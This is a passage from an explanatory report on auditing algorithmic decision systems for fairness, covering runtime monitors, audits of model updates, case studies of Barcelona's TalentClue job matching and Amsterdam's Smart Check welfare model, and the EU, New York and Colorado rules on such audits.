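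The cumulative sum charts that detect slow drift can also track a fairness measure. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) adds up the amount by which the gap exceeds 11 points in each period and raises an alert when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 13 points adds 2 points per period, so the alert comes in the sixth period. Narla tested this only on a simulated shift with no monthly noise. With the lender's noise of about 6 points, the chart would raise an alert roughly every ten months even if the true gap stayed at 10, so the lender would need higher limits or longer periods.

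### Runtime fairness monitors

A runtime monitor is software that reads decisions as the system makes them and updates a fairness estimate after each one. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that need no access to the model. At the lender, one would work like this:

1. It receives a stream of events, such as "group B, credit score 3, refused".
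2. The auditor writes a specification, for example P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B).
3. After each event, the monitor updates its counts and recalculates the difference.
4. It reports a range for the true value and the confidence level of that range. The range narrows as decisions accumulate.

The error bound can be pointwise or uniform. A pointwise bound of 95% means the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that such a monitor will almost certainly be wrong at some moment if it runs forever. A uniform bound of 95% means there is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true value at every moment, as with a confidence sequence. An auditor who may act on any reading needs the uniform bound, although it produces wider ranges.

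Henzinger and colleagues assume that events follow a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state and the probabilities never change. If the monitor has no access to part of the state, such as the credit score, the system must also have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. They tested the monitors on standard examples of bank lending and college admissions, where each update took less than a millisecond.

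Assuming fixed probabilities is a serious limitation when the aim is to find drift. Suppose the lender approves both groups equally for two years and a 10-point gap then opens. Three months later, the average gap over the whole history is only about 1 point. Still, a monitor can calculate past approval rates exactly, but inferring long-run rates requires some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues show this with the example of a system that has refused everyone so far. Its past decisions alone can't establish whether it will start approving everyone tomorrow.

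*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can use a sliding window, such as the last three months, so that old decisions drop out. The auditor writes the fairness rule in one line, and the tool plots the result and marks each time it crosses the limit. For small groups, the auditor can pull the estimate towards an expected value. For example, if the lender approves 2 of 4 applicants, the raw rate is 50%. Adding 20 imaginary applicants with a 30% approval rate brings the estimate to (2 + 6) / 24 = 33%. This reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real problem. The alarms compare an estimate with a fixed limit and, unlike Henzinger and colleagues' method, have no error bound.

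Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on COMPAS, a US system that predicts reoffending, and on content moderation decisions from the Google Play Store. EU law requires large platforms to report such decisions to a public database. In December 2025, software handled more than 90% of moderation decisions about Italian and English content. The share for German content often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Staff schedules would explain that pattern, though the data don't show whether German users got better or worse decisions. A monitor with a one-day window and a tight limit would raise an alarm every week, so the auditor should choose a window that covers whole weeks.

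### Auditing across model updates

An audit can take months, and the vendor may replace the model before the auditor finishes. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which updates would leave the audited result intact. The vendor tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, such as any random forest of a certain size. The auditor estimates the gap in approval rates from a sample of the current model's decisions, then looks for models of the permitted kinds that would keep the gap within a set tolerance of that estimate. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class.

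An earlier method required the new model to give the same answers on a chosen set of test cases. According to Ajarra and Basu, this leaves the vendor almost no room to change the model. Their method lets individual decisions change as long as the fairness gap stays about the same.

The sample required depends on the tolerance and on the variety of permitted models. If the set of models is finite, halving the tolerance requires about four times as many cases, while going from a thousand models to a million requires only about 60% more. If the set is infinite, the sample required depends on how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce, and no sample is large enough if those patterns are unlimited. With two applicants from one group and one from the other, there are eight ways to approve or refuse them, but only five different gaps in approval rates. Auditing a gap can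 therefore take less information than learning the model itself.

In experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was wrong by 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on student data. The experiments covered two datasets and searched only a sample of the possible replacement models. The method covers only the measures the auditor chose, so an update could preserve approval rates while making more errors about one group. If the applicants change, the gap may change even when the new model comes from the prospect class.

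A simpler check is often enough when the new version already exists. The lender can run last year's applications through both versions. Suppose the new version refuses 60 group B applicants for product X that the old one approved, and approves 20 that the old one refused. Group B's approval rate falls from 30% to 26%. If group A's rate stays at 40%, the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The applicants are the same in both runs, so the update must have caused the change. If loan officers decide some cases, the lender also has to assume that the officers would treat those cases as before.

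### When to audit

Liu compares existing rules for when an audit has to take place and proposes a new one, based on changes in the data:

| What starts an audit | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools | A gap that opens soon after the audit |
| A change to the system | A new EU assessment after a substantial modification | Changes in the market or the applicants |
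| A change in the data | Liu's proposal to audit when cheap and expensive homes appreciate at different rates | Changes in anything nobody measures |

In the southern suburbs, the slope moved by nearly a fifth while every assessed value stayed frozen. A rule requiring audits only when the system changes would not have led to one. A yearly audit might have recorded the movement, but it would have cost money even in years when the market was quiet. The county could have tracked the disparity continuously from sales records.

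Liu has not tested whether audits triggered by data work better than audits on fixed dates. Triggered audits also depend on figures that the deployer usually collects and limits that it often sets, so a lender could avoid an audit by choosing a loose limit or not recording race. They may not find small disparities faster, either. At the lender, the betting test would take over a year to find a 5-point gap in product X, and a yearly audit could well find it sooner.

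I would combine the three schedules at the lender. The lender could continuously run a sequential test on each product and compare the old and new versions before every update. An outside auditor would still examine the system once a year.

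## How the methods combine: audits in Barcelona and Amsterdam

Each of the three methods provides information that the others need. Suppose a data review finds that the invented lender's training records include very few older women. The evaluator therefore tests the model on them separately and finds that 8% of the older women who repaid have scores below the threshold, compared with 4% of other borrowers who repaid. These figures become the baseline for monitoring, and the lender sets an alarm limit of 12% for older women. If the rate later reaches 15%, the alarm goes off but usually doesn't identify the cause. The auditor goes back to the data and might find that one supplier has stopped sending pension income.

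Which methods can detect a failure depends on where it starts:

| Failure | Data review | Model evaluation | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Yes | No, if the test uses the same labels | Only if people review cases afresh |
| A group is missing from the data | Yes | No, there are no cases to test | Only if members of the group apply |
| Information from the future leaks into the inputs | Yes | A suspiciously high score is a clue | Yes, but only once outcomes arrive |
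| An input stands in for race or sex | Shows that the input carries the information | Shows the effect on scores | Shows the effect on decisions |
| The model reacts to names | No | Yes, with paired tests | Rarely |
| The threshold is too low for real applicants | Gives a warning if base rates differ | Only if the test cases resemble real applicants | Yes |
| A live data field breaks | Yes, with live samples | No | Yes |
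| Staff misuse the scores | No | No | Yes, if the log records what they do |
| A gap opens after launch | No | No | Yes |

Wrong labels do the most damage, because they can invalidate months of evaluation and monitoring.

Auditors rarely get to use all three methods fully. In Barcelona, the auditors had five years of decisions but no access to the software's matching rules. In Amsterdam, journalists had the model but could see only totals for the people it scored.

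### A job-matching service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of this service by the firm Eticas. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for 30 jobs can appear 30 times.

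The auditors divided the process into seven stages and noted what the agency could not see or did not record at each one:

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer sends a vacancy | A procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | Any comparison between analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | The search terms |
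| 4 | TalentClue searches and ranks candidates | The matching rules, and the filters the analyst used |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who it left out |
| 6 | The analyst picks a shortlist | The reasons for each choice |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic records of the results |

The filters at stage 4 include sex and age. An analyst could have excluded every woman or everyone over 40 from a search without leaving a trace.

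### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, which easily passes the four-fifths benchmark. The shortlists look different once the auditors break them down:

| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
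| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for the others. The mid-salary ratio is only just below 0.80, so it is better evidence of a gap than of a failure to meet the benchmark. The salary figures also leave out many entries. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so their rate must have been higher still in entries with no recorded salary.

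The vacancies matched to women's profiles had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Different occupations don't fully explain this, because women had the lower average in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlists. In healthcare, where women were already the majority of matched candidates, their share was higher on the shortlists.

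Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall rates would have found this system fair. The hiring figures support this, but they are weak evidence because the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers. An audit of overall shortlisting rates would have flagged a problem in at least one year.

### Five years of change

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because more people competed for each vacancy. A gap measured in points shrinks when rates fall, even if women's chances relative to men's stay the same.

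A rough calculation separates the two effects. If women and men had equal numbers of entries and men had the higher rate, the 2017 rates were about 14.75% for women and 21.25% for men, a ratio of 0.69. At that ratio, an overall rate of 9% would have given a gap of about 3.3 points. The fall in rates therefore accounts for roughly three of the five points of narrowing. Women's relative position also improved, with the ratio reaching about 0.87 in 2022.

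An auditor who calculated a single overall shortlisting ratio would therefore have seen it fail the benchmark in 2017 and pass in 2022. The audit has no record of retraining or deliberate correction between those years. It can't establish whether the change came from the applicants, the vacancies, the analysts or an update to TalentClue.

### Missing people and small groups

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contain none at any stage. The paper gives three possible reasons: they never registered, searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the data. Biased searches could keep older people off shortlists, but are unlikely to remove all of them from the list of registered candidates. An age limit in the data or the registration process is more likely. The auditor could check this quickly by asking the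 agency how many of its registered users are 55 or over.

The paper rightly calls its results for the smallest groups only indicative. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 entries (3.51%) and forwarded none to employers. That is only slightly below the one or two expected at the rate for Spanish candidates, whom the agency forwarded in about 0.5% of entries. The 285 entries may also come from far fewer people, in which case the statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence.

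Spanish candidates were shortlisted at a rate of 10.27%, compared with 5.80% for candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU. The audit had no data on language skills or on whether employers recognised foreign qualifications. The paper reports 242 people in the non-EU group and gives the share forwarded as 0.077%, which would be less than one person, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Its gender counts are also inconsistent, because it reports that 24% of records lack gender but that women and men have more than 240,000 entries each, which would be nearly the whole dataset.

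### What the Barcelona audit cannot conclude

The audit shows that women were less likely to reach the shortlist for better-paid and full-time jobs. It can't show why, because three kinds of evidence are missing.

The data don't include candidates' skills or work experience. If men in the mid-salary band had more of the experience that employers asked for, a fair process could have produced the same ratio. The ratio is also harder to judge because candidates with degrees were shortlisted about 40% less often than those who had only finished high school, and women were the majority of graduates. The auditors examined salary, hours, sector and education separately, so they can't say how much of the gap would remain among people who were alike in all four.

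TalentClue's matching rules are also secret. Neither the agency nor the auditors could find out whether the platform uses exact matches, measures of similarity or a model that learned from past hiring. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes the same problem at a Dutch identity office, which had outsourced an algorithm for checking passport photographs and could not independently verify that it assessed them correctly.

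Finally, nobody recorded the analysts' search terms or the reasons for their choices, so an auditor can't tell from the shortlists whether any bias against women comes from TalentClue or from the analysts. TalentClue might rank women lower while the analysts read only the first page of results, or it might rank everyone fairly while the analysts pass over women. In the first case the agency needs a different platform or different settings, and in the second it needs to train and supervise its staff.

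Some of this is easy to fix. The agency could log every search and the profiles it returns. It can't inspect the platform but can query it, so if its contract allows, it could also add invented profiles that differ only in sex and compare where they rank. Galdón-Clavell recommends recording search terms and making access to a vendor's documents and test results a condition of purchase.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

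When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application is suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

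Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), MIT Technology Review's account as republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

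Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. City staff admitted that the label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. It was also far too common, appearing on more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The second weakness matters because Smart Check flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. If about half of the training cases are positive and the scores are calibrated to them, 0.56 means a 56% chance that an investigation is justified. Among ordinary applicants, the chance is much lower. If 7% of them need an investigation, an auditor can convert the score with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

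real odds = odds from the score × real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds

= (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9%. This is only an estimate, because caseworkers may miss cases and the people they investigated differ from other applicants in more ways than this. It still suggests that the 0.56 threshold was far too low, which the auditor could have worked out before the model scored anyone.

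### The first test and the choice of a fairness measure

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists then investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the results showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

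Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch people worse by the last, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. The measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch group and 60% of the other group needed investigating. Rates this high suggest that the figures describe people who were already under suspicion more than applicants in general.

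The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The drawback is that even if the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of both groups, among people who had done nothing wrong, those without Dutch nationality would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch people, because the groups' base rates differed.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

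### The reweighting

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and that 400 of the first group and 600 of the second are labelled investigation worthy. A common version of the method assigns these weights:

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
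| Western, not worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

The model now learns from data in which both groups need investigating equally often, so it is less likely to give higher scores to people whose inputs suggest a non-Western nationality. But the weights balance only the training data, so errors may still differ between the groups among new applicants.

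In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and other applicants about equally often and was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But reweighting widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting also widened this gap, which the city had not looked for.

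Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of this kind of problem, writing that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to some of them, such as migrant women.

### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city had planned it for April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications and failed in three ways:

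- It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had wanted fewer investigations.
- Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.
- It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first test.

The low threshold probably explains the extra flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10.0% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would have a z of only 1.4. With rates of 20.0% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, just large enough to be significant. The pilot therefore raised doubts about the model but was probably too small to measure its bias well.

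The two main accounts also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, may explain the disagreement. *Researchworthiness* says that an enforcement officer checked every flagged application, and that other staff handled the rest and could still refer them. People looked at every case, but only after the model had labelled it. The label may have influenced their judgements, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

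Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the whole project only in autumn 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The register entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do. Those claims date from before the pilot, and an auditor who relied on them would conclude the opposite of what the pilot found.

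### How the journalists checked the city's figures

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through a public records request, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data. So the journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real records and sent back totals. These covered eight ways of dividing applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists used them to discover the disadvantage for parents, which the city's own bias analysis had not examined.

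The arrangement depends on trusting the city, which could have sent false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. A more serious problem was that the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. The conclusions were the same, but an auditor can verify little when a vendor can't repeat its own test.

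### What each method contributed

| | Barcelona | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Data review | Found the missing over-55s and the gaps in the records | Could have shown that the label was vague and the threshold too low |
| Model evaluation | Impossible without access to TalentClue | Found the first bias and passed the corrected model |
| Production monitoring | Found unequal shortlists, but only years later | Found the reversed bias and the extra investigations within months |

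In Barcelona, the auditors did in a single audit the monitoring that the agency could have done every month. The audit was published in 2026, too late to help a woman who missed a shortlist in 2017. Amsterdam had better evidence because it controlled its model, tested it before launch and planned to measure the results. Its evaluation was still falsely reassuring, because the reweighted model passed a test on one set of applications and then failed on another.

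### Whether stopping Smart Check was a success for auditing

On one view, Amsterdam's monitoring worked as it should. The city tried the model on a limited number of people to learn whether it was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers, found that it was neither, and stopped. DUO, by contrast, used its risk profile for student grants for eleven years.

However, the city had reasons for doubt long before the pilot. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, its Participation Council called for an end to the project. This committee of benefit recipients and their advocates argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city wanted to find errors as well as fraud, so 3% understates the share of applications it was looking for, but the council had identified the problem of a low base rate. Open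 Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the city to stop. The council's objections did lead the city to drop age and some other variables.

De Zwart's main objection was more basic. He doubts that a government may judge people by data about their past behaviour at all, whatever the model's error rate. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a middle position in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says the measures can show the size of a difference but not whether it is justified. She thinks fraud models could be acceptable in some cases if organisations build them properly, but that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money.

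Others think the city gave up too easily. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their work was biased too. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the city's audit office written weeks before the pilot ended, the city's leaders had similarly agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

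The evidence best supports a conclusion between these views. Monitoring limited the harm from a model that the city should not have launched with that threshold, and a careful data review would probably have prevented the launch. The pilot tested one version on too few people to prove that every such model would fail. It also doesn't show that applicants are better off without a model. By mid-2025, the city had postponed its promised report on caseworkers' bias several times.

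## What laws require and how audits have worked under them

Rules on automated decisions differ in which of the three methods they require and who must carry them out. In the table below, "provider" is the EU's term for the organisation that builds a system, usually the vendor.

| Rules | Data review | Model evaluation | Production monitoring | Who does the work | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
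| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | None, though the audit can use past live decisions | An independent auditor | Within a year of the tool's use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 10: quality and representativeness of the data, possible biases | Article 15: accuracy and robustness | Article 72: a plan for collecting performance data | The provider | Before sale, after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)), and throughout use |
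| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Checks for quality and unintended bias | Expert review, except at the lowest impact level | Scheduled checks of outcomes | The federal department | Before launch, then on a schedule |
| US Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7 (2011) | Quality and relevance of the data | Review of the model's logic, comparison of predictions with outcomes | Continuing checks | Bank staff who did not build the model, or outsiders | Before use, then regularly |

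Of the four, only New York always requires an independent auditor, but it requires the least from that auditor. The other three cover all the methods but mostly let organisations examine themselves.

The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists as high-risk both CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. The invented lender's vendor would therefore have to meet these duties if it sold the system in Europe. Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither sets a numerical pass mark. For both uses, the provider itself checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Liu notes that Article 72 doesn't specify what should trigger a review once the system is in use, so the provider largely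 decides how much drift warrants one.

Canada's directive binds federal departments. Before launching a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to how seriously its decisions could affect people. Departments have stricter duties for systems at higher levels.

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter told banks to have someone other than the developers challenge each model. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) still counts this as self-assessment, because it lacks strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The letter was about losses from wrong or misused models, so a bank could follow it carefully without ever comparing approval rates between groups, which fair lending law covers separately.

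### What changed in 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised standard", one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The Commission requested these standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first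 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is one of those still in draft. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English version dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final requirements are based on that idea, an auditor may have to accept the company's view of which biases matter.

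Critics may also have little time to change the text. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary fast track under which a draft that does well in its public enquiry skips the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If the bias standard is fast-tracked, companies could follow its first edition for some time before anyone fixes the faults reviewers found.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may help auditors who lack data on protected groups.

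Colorado's 2024 act required an impact assessment when an organisation deployed a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. According to Liu, a replacement signed in May 2026 removes these duties from 1 January 2027 and concentrates on notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. These rights can help a person who has been refused a loan, but she won't learn from them whether the lender approves her group less often than others, because nobody has to calculate approval rates by group.

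### What New York's audits measure

New York offers the best evidence on how compulsory audits work because its law has been in force since July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of use, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

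The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties if one treats the score as the main factor and the other says it gives several factors equal weight.

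For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. This can miss a large gap if the employer uses a higher threshold. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and the employer interviews the top 100:

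| | Group A (500 people) | Group B (500 people) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| In the top 100 | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The published audit would report 0.92, although an applicant in group B has less than half the chance of an interview.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.43 has complied, though other discrimination laws still apply. Cen and Alur add that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city does not seem to be planning to revise the rules soon. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral costs, but none for hiring tools in that chapter.

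### Why a missing report isn't proof of a breach

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audit reports in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and at least two students searched for most employers. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

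| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the result doesn't show that 95% of them broke it. Galdón-Clavell comes close to that conclusion when she cites the result as 5% of "covered employers". An employer may have no visible report for several reasons, only some of which are breaches. It may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be waiting for an auditor, may not know about the law, or may have put the report where the students didn't look. It may also have an audit and be hiding it.

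Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published a report is breaking the law. The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers used a covered tool. If 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city did, about 27 owed a report, and the 14 that published one would be roughly half of them. If 80% did, about 214 owed a report, and the published share would be 7%.

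The employers' replies are inconclusive. Only 26 answered, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Two supplied reports that the students had missed. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it can't represent retail or warehouse work, where employers may use different tools.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. In a companion study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer withdrew a report with two ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

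An employer has a financial reason not to publish its ratios. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.80 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case or a private lawsuit, which might cost far more. The law gives employers that publish honestly no protection from such cases.

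### What 116 published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every New York audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contain 116 audits by 11 known auditors. Each audit covers one tool and one position. The researchers put the results into a common format and checked each entry against the original.

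At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 published ratios (2.3%) were that low. The percentages differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and an audit reports many ratios, one for each sex, race and combination. If an audit had 20 ratios and each independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 37%. The later collection is also larger. Low ratios are therefore a small share of all the published figures, even though just over half of the audits contain at least one.

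All the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of that for a group of White applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

Many of the figures are hard to rely on:

- **Invented data.** The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used them. One audit drew its applicants' scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour nobody on average, so the audit would have given much the same result for any tool.
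- **Other employers' data.** An audit can pool data from several employers, with the risks of pooled ratios described earlier. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to share some results, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. An applicant usually can't tell how much of a report describes the employer she is applying to.
- **Wrong calculations.** By the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but in 54% of the audits at least one did.
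- **Missing details.** The researchers couldn't find the job or position for 62% of the audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool for 86%, although the law requires the date.

Missing group data cause the most uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios as if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that a reported ratio of 0.85 isn't a secure pass.

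The audits are also of little help in tracking change. Of the 25 reports found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart in 2024. Some employers or auditors overwrote the first report by posting the new one at the same web address, and some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Reports often lacked a version number, so a change in the ratios might come from a new model, new applicants or a different choice of data.

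The collection includes only published audits that the team found, so tools with worse results may be missing from it.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP acts on complaints, so enforcement depends on people who rarely know that a tool has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

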